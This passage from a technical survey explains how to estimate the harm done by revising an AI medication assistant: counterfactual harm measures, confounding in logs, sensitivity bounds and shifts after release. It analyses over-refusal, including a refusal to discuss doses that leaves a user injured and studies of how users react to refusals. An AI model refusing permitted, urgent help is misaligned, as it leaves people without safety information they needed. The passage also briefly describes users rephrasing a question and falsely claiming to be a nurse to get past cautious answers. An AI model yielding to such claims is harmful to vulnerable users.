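Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, illustrates the problem with a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version might not change whether anyone clicks, or it might be that half of the users would click only on the new version and the other half only on the old one.

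For one person, the bounds depend on what happened to them:

| What happened | Chance that the other answer would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|
| Detailed answer, harm | 90% to 100% |
| Detailed answer, no harm | 0% to 2.5% |
| Cautious answer, harm | 0% to 100% |
| Cautious answer, no harm | 18.4% to 20.4% |

The first row is (20% − q)/20% and the third is (2% − q)/2%. An evaluator can be fairly sure that a cautious answer would have helped someone who came to harm after a detailed one, but the log contains no information about whether a cautious answer was to blame for harm that followed it.

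Kallus shows that recording more about people can narrow the bounds. Suppose half of those who ask sensitive questions can't reach a pharmacist. Of these, 1% come to harm after a detailed answer and 3% after a cautious one. Among the other half, 39% come to harm after a detailed answer and 1% after a cautious one. The averages are still 20% and 2%. But switching to cautious answers must harm between 2% and 3% of the people without a pharmacist who would have been unharmed by a detailed answer, and between 0% and 1% of the others. Overall, the switch newly harms between 1% and 2% of people, so it must hurt someone.

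The real revision raises the share of cautious answers from 50% to 90%, so it doesn't change every answer. Out of 1,000 people with sensitive questions, 400 might switch from a detailed answer to a cautious one, with none switching the other way. The revision would then newly harm 0 to 8 people and spare 72 to 80. If the two assistants chose their answers independently, 450 people would switch to a cautious answer and 50 to a detailed one. The revision would then newly harm 9 to 19 people and spare 81 to 91, but the net reduction is 72 people harmed in both cases.

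### Assumptions that give a single answer

To get a single number, an evaluator has to assume something about the unobserved circumstances. The usual assumption is *monotonicity*: the response that lowers the risk on average never harms anyone whom the other response would have spared. Only model A satisfies this assumption, with 0% newly harmed and 18% spared. Monotonicity is also the assumption most favourable to the new policy, and data like these can't test it. An auditor who worries that caution leaves some people without help shouldn't start from an assumption that rules this out.

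*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extends the idea to more than two outcomes with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome i happened. Under this condition, a different action could have led to outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i.

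Their *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition. For each outcome j, it draws a random number gj from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The outcome that happens is the one with the largest value of

log pj + gj

where pj is the probability of outcome j. This rule produces every outcome with the right probability. To find out what would have happened under another response, the evaluator draws sets of gj that agree with the real outcome, replaces the probabilities with those for the other response, and checks which total is now the largest.

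With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model also gives 0% for the share newly harmed. The result can change if the evaluator divides harm into kinds. Suppose detailed answers lead to poisoning in 19.5% of cases and to missed treatment in 0.5%, while cautious answers lead to poisoning in 0.2% and missed treatment in 1.8%. The totals are still 20% and 2%, and the bounds on the share newly harmed are still 0% to 2%, but the model now gives about 0.8%, a figure whose precision comes from the assumption and the choice of categories.

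Oberst and Sontag use the model mainly to find cases that experts should read. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a new treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Self-normalised importance sampling gave the new policy a higher estimate than the old one, although the new policy was much worse. The average over the Gumbel-max counterfactuals was too high by a similar amount.

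However, the counterfactuals also identified the 10% of patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and their other vital signs are normal, so it wrongly predicted that this patient would live. The prediction still led to a record that exposed the fault. A developer could likewise ask pharmacists to read the conversations in which a new assistant is predicted to prevent the most harm.

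Buesing and colleagues use counterfactuals about individual episodes to better estimate a policy's average performance. Their method, *counterfactually guided policy search*, infers the circumstances behind each logged episode, simulates a new policy in those circumstances, and uses the results to improve the policy. Unlike importance sampling, which only reweights logged outcomes, it can predict outcomes that never happened. It also improves on simulating everything from scratch because the circumstances come from real episodes, so researchers don't have to guess how common each one is.

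The researchers tested the method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which the player could see each square only about a tenth of the time. The method evaluated policies better than ordinary simulation did, and it found better policies. Its estimates are unbiased only if the model of the environment is right. But choosing between models like A and B doesn't affect the estimates, since both models give a 2% harm rate if everyone gets a cautious answer.

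### What counts as harming someone

Two policies can have the same average results and still differ in whom they hurt. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But 10% of patients given the second drug die when they would have lived without treatment, and the first drug causes no such deaths.

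Their measure compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, here no treatment:

counterfactual harm = E[max(0, U(z*) − U(z))]

U is how well off the person is, z is the real outcome, and z* is the outcome under the default. The average covers all the circumstances that fit what happened. Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped, and an action's expected advantage over the default equals its benefit minus its harm. If cautious answers are the default, and U is 1 for people who are fine and 0 for people who come to harm, detailed answers to sensitive questions have a harm of 18% to 20% and a benefit of 0% to 2%.

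Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the default it is compared with. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, Richens and colleagues would make handing them over the default, so keeping them would harm him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

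- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They object that if following the guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them can never be counted as harming anyone. The measured harm would be zero even if a patient had a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for anything but simple models.

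The definitions also handle backup causes differently. Suppose someone takes a dangerous dose that the assistant gave them, but would have found the same dose on a website a minute later. A simple comparison of outcomes shows no harm, because the person would have taken it anyway. Beckers and colleagues still find harm, because their test of causation can hold fixed the fact that the person never used the website. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by following only some causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues argue that this gives the evaluator too much freedom to choose paths that give a preferred result.

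Suppose someone realises late at night that they have taken a double dose of a heart drug, and asks an assistant how dangerous it is. The assistant refuses to discuss doses and suggests asking a pharmacist. The person waits for the pharmacy to open and suffers a lasting injury. Suppose also that a direct answer would have sent them to hospital in time to prevent it.

| Default | Did the refusal harm them? |
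|---|---|
| Action: refuse questions about doses | No |
| Action: give urgent safety advice | Yes |
| Utility: what they would have had with no assistant, including the injury | No |
| Utility: freedom from a preventable injury | Yes |

Neither definition can be applied until someone decides what the person was entitled to expect, and a specification can set this. If a revision adds a duty to give urgent safety advice, the assistant is like the shop that has taken Bob's money, and the same refusal becomes a harm.

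The judgment also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a fence and injures its driver to avoid a worse crash. In their terms, this harms the driver but doesn't *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted the driver, and this would have avoided any injury, the harm is strict. Similarly, a refusal can look justified when the only alternative is a full account of lethal doses, but much less so when the assistant could have told the user to go to hospital immediately.

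### Limiting harm when choosing a policy

A developer who chooses the policy with the best average result gives no extra weight to harms that the policy itself causes. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the counterfactual harm from each action's utility. They applied this method to a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a slightly lower dose reduced harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

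They also prove a limit on measures that depend only on the context, action and outcome, such as a harm rate. Under mild conditions, for any such measure, some change in how outcomes arise would make maximising it lead to needless harm. Another action would then be at least as good for the person on average and cause less harm. Retraining after the change doesn't help. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely.

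*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) applies the measure to vehicles that learn by trial and error. Ordinary safety training also penalises a vehicle for collisions it could not have avoided. Their method penalises only the violations that a default safe policy, such as braking, would have prevented or made less severe. In simulations of a rover on a slippery track and a lorry parking with a trailer, it produced safer policies than existing methods. The simulator recorded random events, so the same events could be rerun under the vehicle's policy and the default one, but nobody has such a record of a real person's circumstances.

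Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the idea to decisions made in several stages. They subtract a penalty for the *harm rate*, by which they mean the share of people who do worse than they would have done under a reference treatment. They calculate it as

Φ([r′ − r] / √[σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′])

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of outcomes under the chosen treatment, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference treatment, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ describes how closely a person's outcome under one treatment matches their outcome under the other. It can't be estimated from the data, because nobody receives both treatments at once. If a treatment raises the average outcome by half a standard deviation and the standard deviation is the same under both treatments, the share harmed is 36% when ρ is 0, 31% when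 ρ is 0.5, and zero when ρ is 1.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four drug combinations. The ranges in the last row cover three values of ρ and three penalty sizes.

| Policy | Average outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with a penalty | 4.90 to 5.70 | 6.5% to 13.0% |

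The penalty lowered outcomes by 6% to 19%, though Li and colleagues call the outcomes with and without it comparable. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse off the harmed patients were, which a harm rate doesn't measure. The researchers sensibly recommend trying several values of ρ. Their formula would normally give a different harm rate for the unpenalised policy at each value, but they report 26.8% for all of them. The results therefore seem to show how ρ affects the policy the method learns, but not how much it affects the measurement of harm.

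*Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring risk for groups. Its *average conditional risk* is the share of the population in groups that do worse on average under the new policy than under the old one. Suppose one policy gains 4 points for one half of the population and loses 2 for the other, while a second policy gains 1 point for everyone. Both gain 1 point on average, but the first has a conditional risk of 50% and the second has a risk of zero. This measure can be estimated from data because it needs only each group's averages.

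In the medication example, the conditional risk is zero if the evaluator groups conversations only by whether the question is routine or sensitive, since neither group does worse. If the evaluator also records who can't reach a pharmacist, the conditional risk rises to 5% of all conversations, because harm in that group goes up from 2% to 2.8%. The revision can therefore hurt some people even when the conditional risk is zero. The conditional risk can also be much higher than the share of people harmed, because it counts everyone in the affected group.

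Jia and colleagues choose the policy with the best expected result while keeping the expected conditional risk below a limit. They use Bayesian statistics, combining the data with prior assumptions to calculate the probability that each group would do worse. Under this limit, the method tends to keep the old policy for groups whose results are uncertain.

One test of the method used a scoring system from the Vietnam War. The US military rated the security of each region from 1 to 5, and commanders used the ratings when choosing targets for air strikes. The old system always gave the same score for the same inputs, so the data couldn't show what a different score would have done, and the estimates relied heavily on prior assumptions. With regional safety as the goal and no limit on risk, the method raised the score of every region rated 2 or 3, which would probably have meant fewer strikes.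 With a limit of 10%, it raised 46.5% of the 2s and 94.5% of the 3s. With a limit of 1%, it raised only 13.8% of the 2s and 1.4% of the 3s, and lowered a few 3s. A strict limit mostly preserves the old policy, which is safe only if the old policy was, and earlier research had found that the strikes were largely counterproductive.

### When an auditor needs individual claims

Averages are enough for most decisions about a release. An auditor can use them to compare two versions of an assistant, check a version's harm rate against a limit, or find groups that would do worse. None of this requires knowing who would have been harmed under the other version.

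An auditor needs claims about individual cases to support the statement that a revision made nobody worse off. Data can disprove that statement, as in the group without a pharmacist, but can prove it only in extreme cases, such as when nobody comes to harm after the new response.

Compensation and incident reports also concern individual cases. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake. Bounds may be enough for this. For someone who was harmed after a detailed answer, the probability that a cautious answer would have prevented the injury is between 90% and 100%. That meets the test if the test is "more likely than not", provided that nothing sets this person apart from others who asked sensitive questions.

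For someone who came to harm after a cautious answer, the range of 0% to 100% doesn't show whether a different answer would have prevented it. A larger log wouldn't narrow the range, but evidence about the person might. In the case of the double dose, messages showing that the person waited for the pharmacy to open would help, together with a doctor's opinion that earlier treatment would have worked.

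## Confounding in logged data

Importance sampling assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the response and the harm. A *confounder* is an unrecorded factor that affects both. With a confounder, people who got different kinds of responses also differ in a way the log doesn't show, and an evaluator can mistake that difference for an effect of the responses.

In the medication example, the sensitivity of the question becomes a confounder if the log omits it. Suppose the developer removes the questions for privacy and gives an outside auditor only the type of each answer and its grade under the new standard. The auditor also knows that the old assistant gave detailed answers in 86% of conversations and that the new one would do so in 82%.

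| Answer | Logged | Violations | Weight | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8,600 | 181 | 0.82/0.86 = 0.95 | 172.6 |
| Cautious | 1,400 | 19 | 0.18/0.14 = 1.29 | 24.4 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | | 197 |

The estimate is 1.97%, the same as the estimate from the earlier harm model that used only the type of answer. The true rate is 1.28%, so the auditor finds only 0.03 points of the 0.72 percentage point improvement. The old assistant more often gave cautious answers when questions were sensitive, so 36% of its cautious answers went to sensitive questions, compared with 6% of its detailed ones. Cautious answers therefore appear about two thirds as harmful as detailed ones overall, although on a sensitive question they are only a tenth as harmful.

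The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The weights average exactly 1, and the effective sample size is 99% of the log's size. A doubly robust estimate is also 1.97%, because the harm model and the weights both omit the same confounder.

### When language-model logs are confounded

Doctors act on things that never reach the record, such as how ill a patient looks, but a language model's response depends only on its input and on the random numbers that the software uses to pick each word. If x contains the whole input, then once x is fixed, nothing else about the user can affect the choice of response. Whether a nurse or a frightened teenager is asking about a dose may affect the harm, but it can't affect the response unless something in the input indicates who is asking. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) calls a similar assumption natural for systems that keep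 no memory between requests.

Real products often log less than the whole input, and the logged response may not come from the model alone:

| Missing from the log | How it can confound |
|---|---|
| Routing | A router sends questions it considers risky to a more careful model |
| Memory | A stored note about a heart condition makes the assistant cautious, and the condition also makes a wrong dose more dangerous |
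| Retrieved documents | A search finds a warning about two drugs, mostly when the combination really is dangerous |
| Human review | A reviewer who has read the user's earlier complaints rewrites the answer |
| Filters | A filter replaces detailed answers for accounts with a high risk score |

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that routing can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a small model violates the standard on 1% of routine questions and 10% of sensitive ones, and a large model violates it half as often on each. The router sends the large model 90% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the routine ones. If 10% of all questions are sensitive, the large model's violation rate in the log is 2.75% and the small model's is 1.11%. The same problem arises when users choose their own model. In Jin and Syrgkanis's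 example, a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and also rates its summaries more generously.

Some gaps in the log don't cause confounding. If the router picks a model at random to balance server load, its choice is unrelated to how dangerous the question is. A filter that reads only the logged conversation doesn't cause confounding either, but the evaluator then needs the probabilities of the model and filter together, because the model's own probabilities are wrong for the final text. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to correct for routing. For a developer with access to the router's code, the answer depends on whether the log contains every input the router uses.

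### Outcomes that the log records selectively

A log can also lack a record of the harm being estimated. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) is among the papers that address what statisticians call *selective labels*, outcomes that can be observed only after certain decisions. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant. Similarly, when an assistant refuses a request, the log doesn't show what an answer would have caused.

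If the old assistant refused every question of some kind, overlap fails and reweighting can't help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even if the log records every relevant factor. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' decisions where those are consistent. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but it would be circular for an assistant, because an evaluator who treats consistent refusals as proof of danger will never discover that the old rules were too strict.

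Estimation gets harder when the person deciding has information that the log doesn't record. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data give only a range of possible results unless the evaluator makes further assumptions. Having several reviewers can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses *instrumental variables*, which are factors that change the decision but have no other connection with the outcome. If a company assigns cases to strict and lenient reviewers at random, the two groups of cases are alike on average, so the extra answers that lenient reviewers approve show what would have happened if strict reviewers had approved some of the answers they refused.

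User reports are selective in a different way, because they can miss harm that followed an answer the assistant gave. Suppose the medication rates count injuries, and people report half of the injuries that follow a detailed answer but only a tenth of those that follow a cautious one, perhaps because people sent to a pharmacist stop using the assistant. On sensitive questions, the reported rates are then 10% for detailed answers and 0.2% for cautious ones, instead of 20% and 2%. The revision appears to cut injuries on these questions by 77%, when the true figure is 65%. Human grading can have the same flaw if annotators skip long or difficult conversations, as Frauen and colleagues warn.

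### How far hidden factors could move an estimate

An evaluator who suspects a confounder but can't measure it can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The usual version sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how much hidden factors can change the odds of a response (its probability divided by one minus its probability). If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. If Γ is 2 and the old assistant was cautious half the time, a hidden factor could have moved that share to anywhere between 33% and 67%.

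Take one kind of question and one kind of answer. Let e be the share of cases that got this answer and p the violation rate among them. The other 1 − e got something else, and nobody knows what rate p′ they would have had with this answer. If everyone had got it, the rate would be

e × p + (1 − e) × p′

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p′/p equals the odds of getting the other answer among cases where this one would be a violation, divided by the odds of getting the other answer overall. The assumption keeps this ratio between 1/Γ and Γ, so

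e × p + (1 − e) × p/Γ ≤ rate ≤ e × p + (1 − e) × p × Γ

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) gives the equivalent limits for importance weights, with the correct weight between e + (1 − e)/Γ and e + (1 − e)Γ times the calculated one.

Suppose the medication log does record which questions are sensitive, but a note in the old assistant's memory may have influenced its answers to them. The new assistant won't use the note. Each kind of answer went to half of the sensitive questions, so with Γ = 2 the rate for cautious answers is between 1.5% and 3%, and the rate for detailed ones is between 15% and 30%. Combining these in the new assistant's proportions and adding the 0.90 points from routine questions, which the revision doesn't affect, gives the third row of this table:

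| Γ | Old share of cautious answers, depending on the note | Possible harm rate of the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.28% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 1.22% to 1.38% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 1.19% to 1.47% |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 1.15% to 1.66% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 1.14% to 1.85% |

The old assistant's 2.0% rate comes from a simple count, so confounding can't distort it. The new assistant looks safer up to a Γ of about 5.4, where the top of its range reaches 2.0%. Above a Γ of 4, the calculation also has to limit how rare the harmless detailed answers can be. The claim that the new rate is below 1.5% fails at a Γ of about 2.2. With no limit on Γ, the new rate could be from 1.09% to 6.09%. Sampling error would widen all these ranges.

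*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. But the evaluator chooses Γ, and a small enough Γ makes any range narrow. To choose Γ, the evaluator can ask experts how the old decisions were made, or check against an experiment, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does for a job-training programme that had made people eligible at random. Another way is to calculate how strong a known factor would have been if the log had omitted it. In the auditor's log, 14% of all answers were cautious, compared with 50% of answers to sensitive questions. That is a sixfold difference in the odds, so a Γ of 2 would have been far too low if the log had omitted sensitivity.

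The auditor couldn't have used the formula above anyway. It assumes that the new policy doesn't depend on the hidden factor, but the new medication assistant's answers depend mainly on whether the question is sensitive.

### Several decisions in a row

Confounding can compound over a conversation. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which a hidden coin flip decides whether the outcome is good and slightly changes the odds of each decision. The decisions themselves have no effect on the outcome. If Γ is 2, the first of two actions is chosen 59% of the time when the outcome will be good and 41% of the time when it will be bad. The true success rate of always taking this action is 50%. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling would estimate it at 59% for one decision, 85% for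 five and 97% for ten.

(Namkoong and colleagues use Γ to compare two people with the same record, while the formula in the last section compares one person with the average. Moving from 33% to 67% is a Γ of 4 by their measure and 2 by the other, so figures from different papers need care.)

The researchers studied cases where confounding affects only one known decision, because ranges that allow for it at every step quickly become useless. They simulated patients with sepsis, in whom unrecorded illnesses might influence the first decision about antibiotics, after which the staff follow a protocol. Their method searches for the reweighting of outcomes, within the limit Γ, that is worst for the policy. A simpler bound multiplies every weight by Γ or 1/Γ without requiring the weights to average 1.

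When the true Γ was 5, the new method could show that giving antibiotics immediately was better until the assumed Γ reached 5.6. The simpler bound became uninformative at 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, a standard estimate ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher when the true Γ was only 2, and the new bounds correctly showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. The method doesn't extend easily to even two or three confounded decisions, and beyond about ten steps the researchers also found poor overlap.

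*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows confounding at every step of a process that never ends. It uses how often each policy visits each state in the long run, which avoids multiplying weights. Its bounds are *sharp*, so every value in the range fits the data and the assumptions, and no method could narrow the range without more information. In a small test, a hidden factor moved the probability of an action between 25% and 75%, which is a Γ of 3. The bounds for that Γ contained the true value in every version of the environment.

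The method assumes that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. This factor can be a fixed trait, such as income, or a new random event at each step. A user's unrecorded state of mind probably violates this assumption, because a dismissive answer can make someone more desperate. The exact calculation is practical only for a small number of states. For larger problems, the researchers use an approximate search, which may miss the worst case and give too narrow a range.

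*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) makes the calculation easier for large problems. It adapts fitted Q evaluation so that each step uses the worst average that the limit allows, which a formula gives without a search. The method also assumes that hidden factors arise afresh at each step, so it has the same trouble with a user whose state of mind develops over a conversation.

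### Removing the bias

The easiest remedy is to log the router's inputs, the memory, the retrieved documents and any edits by filters or reviewers. These then become part of x, and the evaluator can adjust for them. To keep conversations private, the developer can run both models on the full input and give the auditor only each answer's grade and its probability under each policy. In the medication example, the auditor uses those probabilities to calculate the weights 1, 0.2 and 1.8, and gets 1.28% without seeing any of the questions. The auditor still has to trust the developer's probabilities or check a sample of them.

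Randomising the responses removes confounding even when the confounders are unknown. If the software chooses at random between a detailed and a cautious answer, the choice can't depend on the user's health or state of mind, so the users who get each answer are alike on average. A developer can do this for a small share of traffic, as Adyen did, and record the probabilities used.

However, randomising doesn't replace the missing column in the auditor's log. If the old assistant had chosen every answer by a coin flip, the auditor would find violation rates of 2.9% for detailed answers and 1.1% for cautious ones. Both are correct averages over all questions, but combining them in the new assistant's proportions of 82% and 18% gives 2.58%. This is further from 1.28% than before, because the new assistant gives detailed answers almost entirely to routine questions. The auditor still needs to know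 how the new assistant would respond in each case.

Randomising may also be unacceptable where it would be most informative. For example, a developer should not decide at random whether to tell a suicidal person the lethal dose of a drug. The developer can randomise only on questions where experts consider either answer acceptable, but the results then apply only to those questions. Small experiments are also imprecise. If the developer randomised a tenth of the 10,000 conversations, about 50 cautious answers would go to sensitive questions, with one violation expected among them.

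Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small experiment with replay. The experiment assigns models to users at random, which shows how users judge a given output without the bias from choosing their own model. Replay shows what each model would write. Averaging the judgements over the replayed outputs gives each model's value:

value of model a in context x = average of r(x,m) over outputs m that a produces in x

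Here r(x,m) is the average outcome of output m in the experiment. The paper proves that these two sources are enough under its assumptions, and that the old log can only make the estimate more precise. The proof covers single responses, not longer conversations, where the user's hidden state also affects the model's next input.

They tested several estimators on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, drawing artificial logs and experiments from the same set of graded summaries. They measured how far the recommended model's score fell below the best model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised labels, this shortfall was 0.017 for the experiment alone and 0.013 for the best method that used a log of 2,000 cases. With 200 labels, the experiment alone was slightly ahead, at 0.012. But it was worse at estimating the models' average scores, with a typical error of 0.084 compared with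 0.048 for the confounded log alone. A few hundred labels spread over 20 models are probably too noisy, so an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one.

A third remedy is to ask experts what would have happened if the old system had responded differently. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, show that adding these labels to the log as extra cases can create bias. In their example, two equally common situations have outcomes of 1 and 0 whatever action is taken, so every policy scores 0.5. If an expert labels the missing action only in the first situation, that situation appears twice in the enlarged log and the estimate rises to 2/3. They avoid this by splitting the weight of each original case between its real outcome and the expert's labels, so that the case still counts only once.

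For example, suppose the old assistant gave a detailed answer to a sensitive question, and the answer was a violation. An expert judges that a cautious answer would have had a 2% chance of being a violation. The new assistant would give the detailed answer 10% of the time and the cautious one otherwise, so this case contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118 to the estimate. If every case has an outcome for both answers, it no longer matters why the old assistant chose the one it did, so the confounding disappears. The same is true if experts label a random sample of cases, but not if they label only the easy ones.

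But the labels have to be right for each individual case. An expert who can't see the note in the assistant's memory may make the same mistake as the evaluator. Experts can also judge whether a rule was broken much more reliably than whether someone was injured. For injuries, contacting a random sample of users, including those who never reported anything, is likely to be more informative. Parbhoo and colleagues suggest first working out which quantities the existing data can't determine, then focusing expert review and experiments on those.

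## Changes in users and conditions after release

Suppose the medication developer has dealt with every confounder and correctly estimates a harm rate of 1.28% for the new assistant. After release, sensitive questions rise from 10% of conversations to 25%. The new assistant still violates the standard on 1% of routine questions and 3.8% of sensitive ones, exactly as estimated, but its harm rate is now

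0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3.8% = 1.70%

Every conditional estimate was right, but the forecast was still a quarter too low. The comparison between the two assistants was more reliable. The old assistant would have had a harm rate of 3.5% on the same questions, so the new one is still safer.

### Four kinds of shift

Researchers use "distribution shift" for at least four different changes. Three of them affect p(x), π(y|x) and h(x,y), the three factors in the harm rate. The fourth arises because p(x) and h(x,y) can depend on π(y|x).

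| What changes | Medication example | What corrects the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks what | A news story prompts more questions about overdoses | Reweighting or replay, if the developer knows the new mix |
| How the model responds | Training makes the assistant more cautious | Reweighting or replay |
| What harm follows from the same response | A manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet | New grades or new outcome data |
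| How users react to the new policy | People rephrase questions that got cautious answers | Observing users of the new assistant |

*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) handles the first two changes together and assumes the third doesn't happen. Each logged case then needs two ratios, one for the context and one for the response. Sensitive questions have become 2.5 times as common, so a cautious answer to one gets a weight of 2.5 × 1.8 = 4.5. With these weights, the log of 10,000 conversations gives 170 violations, or 1.70%. A replay needs only the ratio for contexts. Both corrections assume that the extra sensitive questions resemble the earlier ones, which may be wrong if the new users are mostly people who have already taken an overdose.

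The second change can continue after release because providers update their models, so a replay describes only the version that the developer tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a study in which researchers put the same questions to Mistral's chatbot for 30 days, during which the company moved their account to a new interface. On five of eight measures, every daily result after the switch fell outside the range of the results before it.

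Statisticians call the third change *concept drift*. If a tablet doubles in strength, the same advice to "take two" becomes dangerous. Reweighting and replay don't correct for this by themselves, but a grader who knows about the stronger tablet can find the new violations. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*: a developer can usually observe a change in contexts and correct for it, but can't work out from old data how outcomes have changed.

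### When the release changes the questions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that alter the data they will later meet. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

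PR(θ) = E over D(θ) of ℓ(z;θ)

Here z is a case and ℓ is the loss. They also define a *decoupled* risk, the loss of one model on data that another model brought about:

DPR(θ0,θ1) = E over D(θ0) of ℓ(z;θ1)

A replay estimates how much harm the new assistant would do in conversations that people had with the old one. The developer wants to know how much harm it will do in the conversations people have with it after release. The two amounts are equal if users behave the same way with both assistants.

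Users and conditions can change after release even if nobody is trying to manipulate the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Users of the medication assistant could also react in several ways.

Some users might rephrase their question after a cautious answer. Out of 100 people with sensitive questions, 90 get a cautious first answer. Suppose half of those 90 ask again, perhaps claiming to be a nurse, and the new assistant gives a detailed answer to 40% of these second attempts. The 100 people then receive about 7.9 violations in total, compared with 3.8 from the first answers alone. Replaying only the opening questions would miss the additional violations, about 4.1.

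Others might switch to another service. If half of the people with sensitive questions do so, the new assistant's harm rate falls to 1.15%, below the forecast, even though none of its answers has improved. If the other service gives everyone who switched detailed answers with the usual 20% violation rate, the original 1,000 people receive about 21 violations in total, compared with 20 before the revision.

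People might also bring new tasks, such as reading the label in a photo of a pill bottle. If 5% of conversations have no counterpart in the log, and nothing else changes, the old data show only that the harm rate is between 1.22% and 6.22%. Outdated conversations added fairly little error to OpenAI's forecasts, but Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

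### How people react to refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured some of these reactions from public logs of 15 models. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. If the text of the request and a score for its riskiness capture everything else that matters, comparing the refused and answered requests shows the effect of the refusal.

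Thirteen combinations of model and conversation pool had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those six was a pool of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, in which 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. For GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. A developer therefore can't assume that one group of users will react like another.

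The study measured only whether people sent another message, so it can't show whether those who stopped went elsewhere. It also measured reactions to single refusals by models whose general behavior stayed the same. People may react differently once they have learned that an assistant refuses often.

In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each rated 18 responses from a system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. This preference makes it more plausible that cautious answers would lead some people to switch to a less careful service.

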